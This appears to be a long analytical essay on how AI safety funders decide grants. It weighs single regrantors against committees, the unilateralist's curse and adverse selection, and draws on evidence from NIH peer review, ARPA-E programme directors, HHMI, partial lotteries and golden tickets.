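If the five judges have identical taste, the advantage disappears. They all approve the same six good projects and nine bad ones, so the number who have to agree makes no difference. If they judge half the applications alike and the rest independently, the gap between the rules is half as large. The partial overlap between SFF's tracks suggests that real panels fall between identical and fully independent judgment.

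The example also assumes that every judge sees every application. If each application reaches only one regrantor, the result is again six good projects and nine bad ones, however many regrantors there are. Giving each project several chances takes time. Five judges who read everything do 1,000 readings. If they pass each application along until somebody approves it, they still do about 870, because most applications are bad and end up being read by all five.

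### When a few successes matter most

The case for accepting many failures is strongest when one success can outweigh them all. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient considers them equally good, since both prevent 500 deaths on average. It doesn't require its staff to agree on a grant, because it thinks compromise tends to remove the most unusual ideas.

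One of Coefficient's historical examples is Katharine McCormick, who paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely avoided the subject. A committee of doctors might well have refused to fund it. But a list of famous successes leaves out the donors who backed unpopular ideas that were in fact bad. Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

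Venture capitalists, whose profits also come from a few big successes, often let one partner decide. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest American firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), and 35 responded. For the youngest companies, 60% let a single partner invest whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal. For more mature companies, the firms mostly switched to majority or unanimous votes.

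Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which each partner assesses a different quality of a company, such as its team or its market. If extreme values of these qualities are common enough, an outstanding company is more likely to be exceptional in one quality than very good in all of them. Most partners will then see a mediocre company, and a majority vote will reject it. In their example, a firm with five partners makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one of them returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if one partner can decide, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if everyone must agree.

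In the model, every rule funds the same number of companies, so the advantage doesn't come from spending more. It does depend on the assumption about extreme values. If values follow a bell curve instead, the best companies tend to be good in many ways, and the usual voting rules do better. The advantage also disappears if partners push pet projects for their own benefit. A regrantor who wants to fund their own student's paper may sincerely believe in it, but under the model, a vote is better in that kind of situation.

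Some direct evidence comes from an American start-up accelerator that received more than 7,000 applications. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, compared 48 companies that the accelerator chose for their high average scores with 63 that it would have chosen by each company's single highest score. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and raised money more often. The study also found some evidence that the 63 included more of the very biggest successes.

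That fits the theory, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The accelerator invested in the 48 and rejected the 63, so its money and help may have kept some of the 48 alive. The big successes among the 63 are more impressive because those companies managed without that support.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found that the accelerator picked better companies after its judges interviewed founders together and discussed them than when each judge scored the paperwork alone. Judges working alone gave scores 8% to 11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or education, and this preference faded after the group interviews. The interviews themselves could explain some of the improvement, because judges learned more about the companies. Still, a person with sole power to decide can discuss the choice with others, as SFF's recommenders do.

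Manifund has a different reason for preferring many people's first $100,000 of grants to a professional's last $100,000. No grantmaker can know everyone, but many people know of a few good projects through their work, friends or location. Comparing first grants with last grants is roughly right for a donor, because an extra $100,000 given to a foundation pays for projects it would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

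But Manifund offers no measurements to support the claim, and "many people" may not include the people it picks. A professional who heard about the same projects might also have funded them. The claim is most believable for grants too small for a large foundation to consider.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) compares the value of finding good projects with the value of rejecting weak ones. Moving $1 million from a project that is only just worth funding to a new one that is ten times as good gains the equivalent of $9 million. Correctly rejecting a $1 million project that is half as good as one only just worth funding gains $500,000, or one-eighteenth as much. If such finds are common, a funder should worry less about letting a few weak projects through and more about giving people a reason to look for strong ones. However, the figures are hypothetical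 and assume that a bad project does nothing worse than waste money.

### When a bad project does harm

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but one person was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

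When one person's yes is enough, a harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In the model, each person's estimate of a project equals its true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project does harm, and a typical error is 1. One judge will mistakenly think the project is worth doing about 16% of the time. With five independent judges, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. With twelve, as many as SFF has recommenders, it is 87%. If three of the five judges had to agree, the chance of approving the project would be only 3%.

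When judges think independently, one of them is therefore more likely to find a good project that the others have missed, but one is also more likely to miss a danger that the others have noticed.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share what they know, hold a vote, or raise their own standards. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead with any project that seems to have positive value. If four people can each act, each should go ahead only if the project's apparent value is at least the size of a typical error in estimating it. A regrantor can do something similar without any mathematics by asking how good a project would look if every other regrantor had considered it and said no.

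The curse also works in reverse when one person can block a project. If a committee requires unanimity, or a programme lets any donor veto a grant, the most pessimistic judge decides. Lightcone Commons therefore has a good reason not to let one donor stop another's grant, even though a veto would make harmful projects easier to stop.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what is now regarded as progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. The record of lone actors may look good only because successes are easier to remember than failures. But most institutions may also be too cautious, so that an occasional optimist brings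 them closer to the right amount of risk. If Coefficient is right that consensus removes unusual ideas, this could be true of grantmaking.

A funder can't fully escape the curse by adopting a strict committee, because AI safety has many funders and a project can go ahead once any of them says yes. A committee that rejects a harmful campaign protects its funder's money and reputation, but the campaign may still get a grant from SFF or a Manifund regrantor. For the same reason, a committee that wrongly rejects a harmless project does less damage than it would if it were the only funder.

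### When others have already said no

A regrantor who comes across an unfunded project often doesn't know whether anyone else has considered it. In the example with 200 applications, a project that one judge approves has a 40% chance of being good. If the other four judges have already turned it down, the chance is only 16%, so the fifth judge should be much less confident, even with the same opinion of the same application.

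*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), describes anonymised cases. Some applicants had produced nothing with earlier grants or had faked data. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common. Several donors had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would approve them and thought they could act faster than the fund, but the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

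Stein-Perlman recommends asking the other funders, but this doesn't always work. The LTFF often couldn't explain a rejection because it had learned some facts in confidence, and because publishing criticism could discourage good applicants from applying. Funders who rely on each other's rejections may also repeat one person's mistake. In one case, an LTFF grantmaker was still looking into mild concerns about a project when another funder paid for it, and the concerns turned out to be unfounded.

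The reason for a rejection matters as much as the rejection itself. Manifund tells its regrantors not to worry too much about projects that Open Philanthropy has passed on, because Open Philanthropy sometimes likes a project but can't accept the risk to its reputation. According to *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Greg Sadler's policy organisation, which Alexander now rates very highly, was one of the projects Becker thought Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on. A regrantor who is willing to be unpopular can do well with projects like that. But if a foundation is worried because a project might embarrass the whole field, the regrantor's courage doesn't remove that risk, and other people will bear some of it.

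### Which projects need a second opinion

For a small research grant, such as $2,000 to present a poster or a few months' salary for someone trying out an idea, one yes should usually be enough. The worst likely result is that the money achieves nothing, and a second reviewer's time could cost a large part of the grant. The unilateralist's curse hardly matters at this scale, but adverse selection still does, so a quick message to another funder is worthwhile.

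Public advocacy is different because a bad campaign can make things harder for everyone working on the same cause. Coefficient warns that such a campaign could set back the policy it was meant to promote. The size of a grant is a poor guide to its risk, since a small one can pay for a very visible protest. But advocacy is also the kind of project a committee is most likely to reject merely because it's controversial. Requiring two independent approvals seems reasonable, preferably with one from someone who knows the politics and didn't already like the campaign.

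The case for collective decisions is strongest for hazardous research, because a funder can't take back a published method for making a dangerous virus. In 1974, biologists who were worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms agreed to stop until they could discuss the risks together. They resumed under shared guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. The agreement needed broad support because one enthusiastic scientist or donor could have ignored it.

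The possible size of the harm matters more than how often projects fail. In a comment on the LTFF cases, one of the founders of Manifold imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of net good. If two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them does 1,000 units of net harm. The founder's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That seems likely for most small research grants but is much less certain for advocacy.

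People also disagree about whether some projects, such as interpretability research, are dangerous. If every such objection counted as a veto, funders would support very little.

As a compromise, a funder could let one person approve a grant unless at least two others object that it could cause serious harm. Suppose four other judges review a harmless project and each has a 10% chance of objecting. They would block it 34% of the time if one objection were enough, but only 5% of the time if two were required. If each judge had a 60% chance of recognising a harmful project as dangerous, the two-objection rule would still stop it 82% of the time. The 10% and 60% figures are made up, and judges who share a blind spot would do worse, but the example shows that a funder can guard against harm without letting any one judge block a grant.

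### Foundations and competing recommenders

Some risky projects may need a funder who stays involved after saying yes. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, Stein-Perlman says he doesn't know whether a foundation or a group of competing recommenders is better overall, but he lists several things a foundation can do more easily. For example, a foundation can require the recipient to do or avoid something as a condition of the grant. An SFF recommender can usually only express a wish, and the recipient doesn't know how much money, if any, that person will direct in future.

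A foundation can also discuss and fund a project in private, which is important for hazardous research, where publicly explaining the grant might spread the dangerous information. Because the foundation will still exist next year, it can promise further support or at least tell a grantee how it is likely to decide. Its staff don't have to compete with one another for the donor's trust, though Habryka points out that bureaucracies also create plenty of pointless work.

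One commenter said that foundations can decide what ought to exist and then look for people to do it. Another, who was trying to do this for reproductive genetics, said that each such grant took days, weeks or even months of work, which was hard to justify without knowing that a budget would be available at the end. Regrantors and Speculators can do some of this, but this second commenter thought their budgets were too small for biology projects that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

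Most of these advantages come from having a lasting budget, which an individual can have too, as Zhang does at AISTOF. SFF's recommenders are the furthest from having one, since they can't count on a budget even within a single round.

Habryka's main reply is that competing recommenders criticise one another. People at a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to hide their disagreements and one another's mistakes from the donor. He thinks rival recommenders with different worldviews will expose weak arguments and so help protect donors from people who are good at sounding convincing. Stein-Perlman wasn't persuaded at first. He expected recommenders to tell donors what they wanted to hear, perhaps even more than foundation staff do, because recommenders know they are competing for donors' approval.

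Both describe real incentives. An SFF recommender who finds a flaw in a colleague's favourite project may end up directing more money, whereas a programme officer who does the same may embarrass their own department. Stein-Perlman has publicly criticised his fellow recommenders, which is at least one sign that rivals speak up. But many recommenders run organisations that apply to the same funders, so they have reasons to stay on good terms with each other. Their criticism also can't stop a grant unless a donor listens to it.

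Foundations have ways of catching their own mistakes. Coefficient Giving asks the staff who investigate grants to forecast how likely the grants are to succeed, then tracks the results. It also lets experienced staff approve some grants at short notice, so it already uses something close to a one-yes rule for people it trusts. A donor can't easily tell from outside how honestly the staff discuss their failures, and Habryka worries that nobody inside has much reason to tell them.

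His argument seems stronger for small research grants, where open disagreement does little harm and a foundation rarely needs to set conditions. For hazardous research, and for campaigns that could hurt other groups, the ability to investigate privately and attach conditions probably matters more. Stein-Perlman also suggests that an S-process could include professional grantmakers or donor-advising organisations among its recommenders. Donors would then get some of a foundation's experience, and the other recommenders could tell donors when they disagreed with the professionals.

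## What has science funding learned about committees and individual judges?

Public science agencies have used committees on a much larger scale than any AI safety funder, and a few have also let one official decide. Researchers have used the agencies' records and some experiments of their own to test two assumptions behind the arguments for either method: that experts can recognise good proposals, and that asking more experts helps.

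### Do reviewers agree with one another?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers also disagreed on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

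This result may count less against committees and individual judges than it seems to, because the NIH had already funded all 25 applications. Judges who can tell an Olympic runner from a beginner may still disagree about the order of the Olympic finalists. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested how much leaving out unfunded applications matters. They measured inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It is 1 if all the reviewers of an application always give it the same score, and 0 if one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

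In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, including rejected ones, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34. Averaging the scores of *n* reviewers cancels out some of their errors. If one reviewer has a reliability of *R*, the average has a reliability of *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*). For three NIH reviewers, that is 1.02 / 1.68, or 0.61, which Erosheva and colleagues count as good agreement. When they included fewer than about the top 70% of applications, the reliability estimate fell to zero.

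Their correction may go slightly too far. They picked the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes most of the visible differences between applications. Other reviewers had picked the 25 applications that Pier and colleagues used, so more of the real differences should have remained. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which the NIH had rejected, and agreement was still low.

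The NIH is fairly typical. Erosheva and colleagues list similar figures for other funders, all from scores that reviewers gave before discussing the applications:

| Funder | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of an average |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about four reviewers) |
| Australian Research Council | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about four) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.50 (about three) |
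| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 0.37 | 0.64 (three) |
| National Institutes of Health | 0.34 | 0.61 (three) |

A regrantor acts like a single reviewer. If regrantors are about as reliable as NIH reviewers, a project that one of them rejects could easily have been funded by another. That doesn't mean a lone judge chooses worse projects, because reliability measures only how much reviewers agree. A judge who disagrees with the others because of something important that only he knows lowers reliability even when he is right, so Evan Hubinger's knowledge of Jesse Hoogland would have counted as noise.

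*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so funders could remove little of it by adjusting each reviewer's scores. Differences between applications explained 24.1%, presumably because some are harder to judge than others. Another 55.2% had no identifiable source. It could come from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular proposal, or from how that person felt on the day.

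Hesselberg and colleagues had also expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but specialists disagreed slightly more. The funders didn't assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder cases. Still, there is little reason to expect AI safety experts to agree with one another just because they know the subject well.

### What discussion changes

Committees usually discuss applications before they settle on a score, which could correct individual mistakes. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on four panels that were set up for research and discussed an overlapping set of applications. On its scale of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the meetings, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, agreement within each panel had risen to 0.67, but agreement between the panels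 was −0.05.

Discussion brought reviewers closer to agreement with their own panel, but no closer to what another panel would decide. This may be partly because members discussed what each score should mean, and each panel developed its own standard. Panels that spent more time on this converged more, but with only four panels, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

SFF's recommenders also revise their curves after discussing the applications. If they behave like these panels, their agreement at the end of a round is weak evidence that a different panel would have funded the same projects. Fitzgerald and Ray's study of a start-up accelerator suggests that discussion can still be useful. A donor who also wants independent opinions could record each recommender's opinion before and after the discussion.

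### Do better scores lead to better research?

Agreement among judges is useful only if they are right. The largest test of whether they are uses more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The original analysis compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each scientist's past publications, funding and institution. According to a summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Committees therefore seemed to learn something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

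Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in results. Grants in the top 2% earned more citations, but between the 3rd and 20th percentiles the scores had almost no predictive value.

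The scores predicted citations only weakly. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile score, 17% led to no citations.

The two analyses can be reconciled. In the reanalysis, a grant scored ten percentile points worse than another earned about 96 fewer citations on average, a large difference given that half of the grants earned fewer than 128. But predictions for individual grants were typically wrong by about 600 citations, because a few grants earned far more than the rest. A funder with thousands of grants can benefit from a small average advantage even if it is almost no help in predicting how any one grant will do. A regrantor who makes eight grants a year can't rely on averages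 in the same way.

Some of the relationship between scores and citations may also come from changes over time. Fang and colleagues point out that papers now earn more citations than they did in 1980, while the NIH has become more selective. Recent grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations. The original analysis avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, and it still found a relationship.

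Neither analysis can show much about the applications that the NIH turned down, because most of those projects never received the money and nobody knows what they would have produced. A committee could reject every unusual idea and still rank the conventional ones correctly, and its scores would look excellent in a study of funded grants. Such a study could also underrate a committee that is very good at rejecting hopeless applications, because those applications aren't in the data.

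The original researchers thought it unlikely that the NIH was rejecting many outstanding proposals, because better scores went with more influential papers across most of the funded range. That is a reasonable guess for ordinary proposals, but it assumes that unusual ones follow the same pattern. Li's study of related reviewers partly avoided this problem by using papers from work that applicants had mostly finished before the funding decision. AI safety funders could rarely do the same, because many of their applicants haven't started their projects yet.

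### Programme directors who overrule the reviewers

The closest parallel to a regrantor in science funding is a programme director at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy. The agency hires technical experts as directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a programme around a problem, such as making batteries for electric cars cheaper, and invites proposals. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and applicants can reply to the comments. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

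In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015. ARPA-E collects scores but doesn't have to follow them, so they could work out what a committee would probably have funded. For example, if a director had picked nine of 74 battery proposals, they compared those nine with the nine that had the highest average scores. They called a project "promoted" if the director funded it despite a score below the cut-off.

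Directors had promoted 55% of the 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015. Choosing without regard to the reviewers' scores would have made the figure about 69%, so the directors gave the scores some weight. When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, while a low score from another made no clear difference. SFF's software has a similar effect.

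Goldstein and Kearney also found that, after controlling for average score, directors were more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative". If one of three reviewers used the word, the chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher. Other flattering words, such as "innovative", had no such association. This is a correlation, so the directors may have been responding to something else in the same proposals.

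The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. They used three definitions of "promoted" and ran 15 comparisons, of which only two showed a difference. Projects with an unusually low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of these results. One or two differences could appear by chance in 15 comparisons, but they could also mean that the critics were sometimes right.

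"About as well" is also imprecise. With 165 projects, promoted ones could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. The study covers only the first few years, which is too early to see much of a breakthrough in energy. Most importantly, nobody observed the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, and Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge that those might have done better, worse or the same. Kearney also discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E money.

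The study shows convincingly that a director who can overrule reviewers can produce a very different set of projects without an obvious collapse in quality. A Manifund regrantor has similar power but much less help. An ARPA-E director sees an average of three outside reviews, compares proposals from an open competition and manages the projects afterwards. When the director has a conflict of interest, a different director handles the proposal. An SFF donor is in some ways more like an ARPA-E director, because the donor also hears several separate opinions before making the final decision.

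Officials don't always use this kind of freedom. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff spend up to 5% of its budget on small exploratory grants without the usual peer review. They used about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project, although an evaluation judged the grants highly successful. An ARPA-E director may find it easier to take risks because they leave after a few years and have no long career at the agency to protect. Lack of time may be another obstacle, since Manifund's first regrantors with large budgets were mostly too busy to look for projects.

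The NIH makes exceptions too. Fang and colleagues cite a government report finding that 13% of the main research grants the NIH funded between 2003 and 2007 had scores worse than the cut-off. In the original analysis of NIH scores, about 1% of grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and these did better than expected from their scores. Staff presumably overruled the committee only when they had a very good reason, so the success of these grants is a better argument for allowing exceptions than for letting staff make every decision.

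### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

People who favour individual discretion often say that committees dislike novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, for 2,130 evaluations in total. Reviewers didn't know who the applicants or other reviewers were, and applicants didn't know who the reviewers were.

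The most novel proposals, those that departed furthest from existing research, received lower scores, though a little novelty helped. The researchers couldn't use random assignment to find out why, because they couldn't make the same proposal more or less novel. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misunderstood ideas that didn't fit the established way of thinking, but they couldn't rule out that very novel projects are less promising on average.

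If they are right about the misunderstanding, adding reviewers won't fix it. The formula for averaging assumes that individual errors are independent and cancel out. When all the reviewers undervalue the same kind of proposal, a larger committee just reaches the wrong answer more consistently. A lone judge can make the same mistake, but an applicant who can ask several judges separately needs only one to avoid it.

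Boudreau and colleagues also found, this time from a proper experiment, that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and if only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. They think this is because experts notice more problems.

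Anonymity may explain why this seems to contradict Li's finding that committees favoured applicants whose work their members had cited. Li's reviewers knew whose applications they were reading, and these reviewers didn't. People may be stricter about subjects they know and kinder to applicants they know. An AI safety regrantor usually knows both the subject and the applicant, so the two effects could partly cancel out. They could also put strangers at a greater disadvantage, if the regrantor is strict with strangers in the same field and generous with friends.

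### Funding people instead of projects

Regrantors often say they are backing a person more than a plan. The best-known evidence for this approach in science comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity. It gives selected biologists long-term support, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. NIH reviews its grants on shorter cycles and expects researchers to deliver what they proposed.

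*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists with NIH money, and also moved into new lines of research. The study tracked 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, according to a summary posted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). The comparison groups included 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a prestigious NIH award.

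HHMI doesn't choose people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records looked most like those of the HHMI group, then compared how much each group changed. Suppose HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers to five, while similar scientists went from two to three. The researchers would attribute two of the three additional papers to HHMI, because the comparison group gained one without HHMI's help.

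These adjustments only account for recorded differences. HHMI's selectors may have chosen people they could tell were close to a discovery, and who would have done better anyway. The programme also combines several advantages, including prestige, a longer horizon and more freedom, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Nintil, a blog that reviewed the study, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It adds that HHMI supports a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself isn't sure how well the approach would work at a larger scale.

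The lesson for AI safety is probably more about the terms of a grant than about who approves it. HHMI supports scientists with excellent records for years, while regrantors often support newcomers for a few months. Regrantors can already offer some of HHMI's flexibility, as Joseph Bloom's donors did when he changed his plans. The LTFF could have copied HHMI's long horizon by offering Logan Smith two years of funding at the start instead of six months at a time.

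### Golden tickets, lotteries and fast grants

Some funders have tried to fix committees without replacing them by giving reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer secure funding for one proposal even if the rest of the committee disagrees. IFP, an American think tank on science and innovation policy, calls this promising and recommends that agencies try it. A golden ticket works like the rule that one yes is enough, but each reviewer can use it only a limited number of times.

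That limit greatly reduces the number of bad projects funded. In the earlier example with 200 applications and five judges, accepting any project with one supporter funded 57 projects, most of them bad. Suppose the committee instead required two supporters, but gave each judge a single ticket to fund a project nobody else liked. The five tickets would fund about one good project and four bad ones. Each ticket has the same poor odds as before, but there are only five of them. The judges would probably do somewhat better in practice, because they would save their tickets for proposals they loved.

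A reviewer could also use a ticket to fund a friend. Funders would need to stop reviewers from using tickets where they have a conflict of interest, and publishing who used each one would help. The ARPA-E results are encouraging, since directors there also preferred projects with one strong supporter. But those directors read all the reviews before choosing, while a reviewer with a ticket could choose without considering anyone else's opinion.

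Partial lotteries rest on the opposite view, that judges can't tell good applications apart. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that reviewers should remove the weaker applications and then choose among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already doing this for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation has since drawn lots between applications near the cut-off that its panels can't separate, and the British Academy has drawn lots among small-grant applications that pass a quality check.

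The NIH reanalysis gives a rough idea of what a lottery would lose. If the agency could fund only half of the grants in the best 20%, choosing by score would fund 58% of the more-cited ones, compared with 50% for a lottery. Whether the extra eight percentage points justify reviewing depends on its cost and how much is at stake. A lottery over the whole group would also make no use of the reviewers' apparent ability to spot the top 2%. A funder could avoid that by funding the clear winners first and drawing lots among the rest.

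The case for saving reviewers' time looks weak at SFF. Twelve recommenders working the nominal 30 hours each would put in 360 hours, and in 2026 they recommended $63.13 million, or about $175,000 an hour. Even if they worked three times as long, slightly more careful review would cost little compared with the sums they recommend. A lottery makes more sense for small grants like BlueDot Impact's, where a long assessment could cost a large part of a $7,000 award. Organisers would still have to exclude projects that could do serious harm, because a lottery would not screen them out.

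The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19, and it promised decisions within 48 hours. In an emergency, a decent choice made this week can be worth more than a better one made next year. IFP reports that the US National Science Foundation also used quick grants to respond to the pandemic faster than the NIH did. IFP suggests combining quick grants with programme officers who can choose projects themselves, which is close to what SFF does with its Speculators.

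### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Cost to applicants | Openness to unusual work | Accountability | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Usually months | Full proposal | Low for very novel ideas | Scores on record, but nobody owns the decision | Large studies of agreement and scores; little on rejected work |
| Programme director | Slowed by two stages of review at ARPA-E | Short paper, then full proposal | High, if the director uses the freedom | One official, with a substitute for conflicts | 165 ARPA-E projects, short-term results |
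| Golden ticket | Same as the committee | Same as the committee | High, for a few projects | One reviewer answers for each ticket | Indirect, from ARPA-E's preference for projects with a champion |
| Partial lottery | Can be faster than full scoring | Full proposal, unless the funder shortens it | Moderate, since projects must pass a first check | Clear rules, but no reason for each result | Indirect, from the weakness of NIH scores |
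| Regrantor | Days to weeks | Often a short post or a conversation | High, but limited by who the regrantor knows | Name, amount and reasons public on Manifund | Selected successes |
| S-process | About five months; faster for Speculation Grants | Full application | High, since one recommender can be enough | Donors see individual choices; the public sees tracks | Detailed records of grants, few results |

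No method does best in every column. A regrantor saves applicants the most time, while committees and ARPA-E give strangers a clearer way to apply. Researchers have studied committees far more than regrantors, so committees' faults are better documented, and a method can look better in the evidence column just because nobody has studied its rejections.

### Which findings apply to AI safety?

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that different judges choose different projects. Disagreement may be greater in AI safety, because its experts disagree about the value of whole lines of research. NIH reviewers may disagree about whether a cancer proposal is excellent, but few of them think cancer research does harm, while the anonymous grantmaker on Lightcone Commons thinks most interpretability work does. An AI safety project's chances could therefore depend even more on who reads the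 application than an NIH proposal's do.

AI safety is a small field, which makes some of these remedies harder to use. Boudreau and colleagues could hide applicants' names because they had 150 short proposals and a large medical school to draw reviewers from. An experienced AI safety recommender would recognise many applicants from the project description alone. The field also has fewer independent experts, so it can't easily find the six or more reviewers that the NIH would need to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for this kind of measure. Averaging would also help less than the formula implies, because many of these experts share the same information.

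Success is also harder to measure in AI safety than in medicine. Medical research at least produces many citations, though these are a poor measure of success and may favor fashionable subjects. AI safety projects include newsletters, training courses and protests as well as papers, and the most common measure of their success, follow-on funding, is hardly independent of the first grant. AI safety funders can learn from the NIH studies how noisy expert judgment tends to be, but not how often a good regrantor is right.

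Regrantors could easily copy ARPA-E's practice of asking for outside opinions without being bound by them. A regrantor considering a $100,000 grant could ask three people for short written reviews, including one likely to dislike the project, and then decide alone. If each review took two hours at the $60 an hour that Becker used for Long's time, all three would cost $360. That is 0.36% of the grant, but it would be 60% of the $600 that one regrantor gave towards presenting a poster.

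## How should a funder or a regrantor be evaluated?

A regrantor who paid for outside reviews, as ARPA-E does, would want to know whether the grants got better. To find out, someone would first have to decide whether to judge a single grant, the person who chose it, the programme that gave that person a budget, or the range of projects across the whole field.

A good result for one of these doesn't guarantee a good result for the others. Joseph Bloom's original plan came to little, yet Marcus Abramovitch seems to have judged Bloom himself well. A programme can have excellent judges and still waste hundreds of applicants' time. Several excellent programmes can compete to fund the same organisations while an unfashionable line of research gets no funding.

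Charity evaluators tend to look at programmes. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund, partly because it had high-quality applicants, and set aside half the budget of a new fund for it. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund among the next to re-examine, because Giving What We Can had last looked at both in 2023. By November 2026, according to Manifund, the LTFF had closed and Longview was closing the Emerging Challenges Fund. Evaluations like these take a lot of work and can go out of date as soon as the people involved change.

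The field as a whole is harder to evaluate because nobody runs it. In August and September 2026, the LTFF closed, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot Impact, and the GTR AI Safety Fund opened to individuals. Each decision may look sensible on its own, but someone who wants six months' salary to move into AI safety needs to know whether there are now more people to ask or fewer.

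### What the usual measures capture

Follow-on funding shows that another funder, often with more money and more time to investigate, also wanted to support the project. That agreement may reflect only shared taste. If a regrantor and a foundation's staff overrate the same kind of research, the regrantor's grants will attract plenty of later funding and look excellent.

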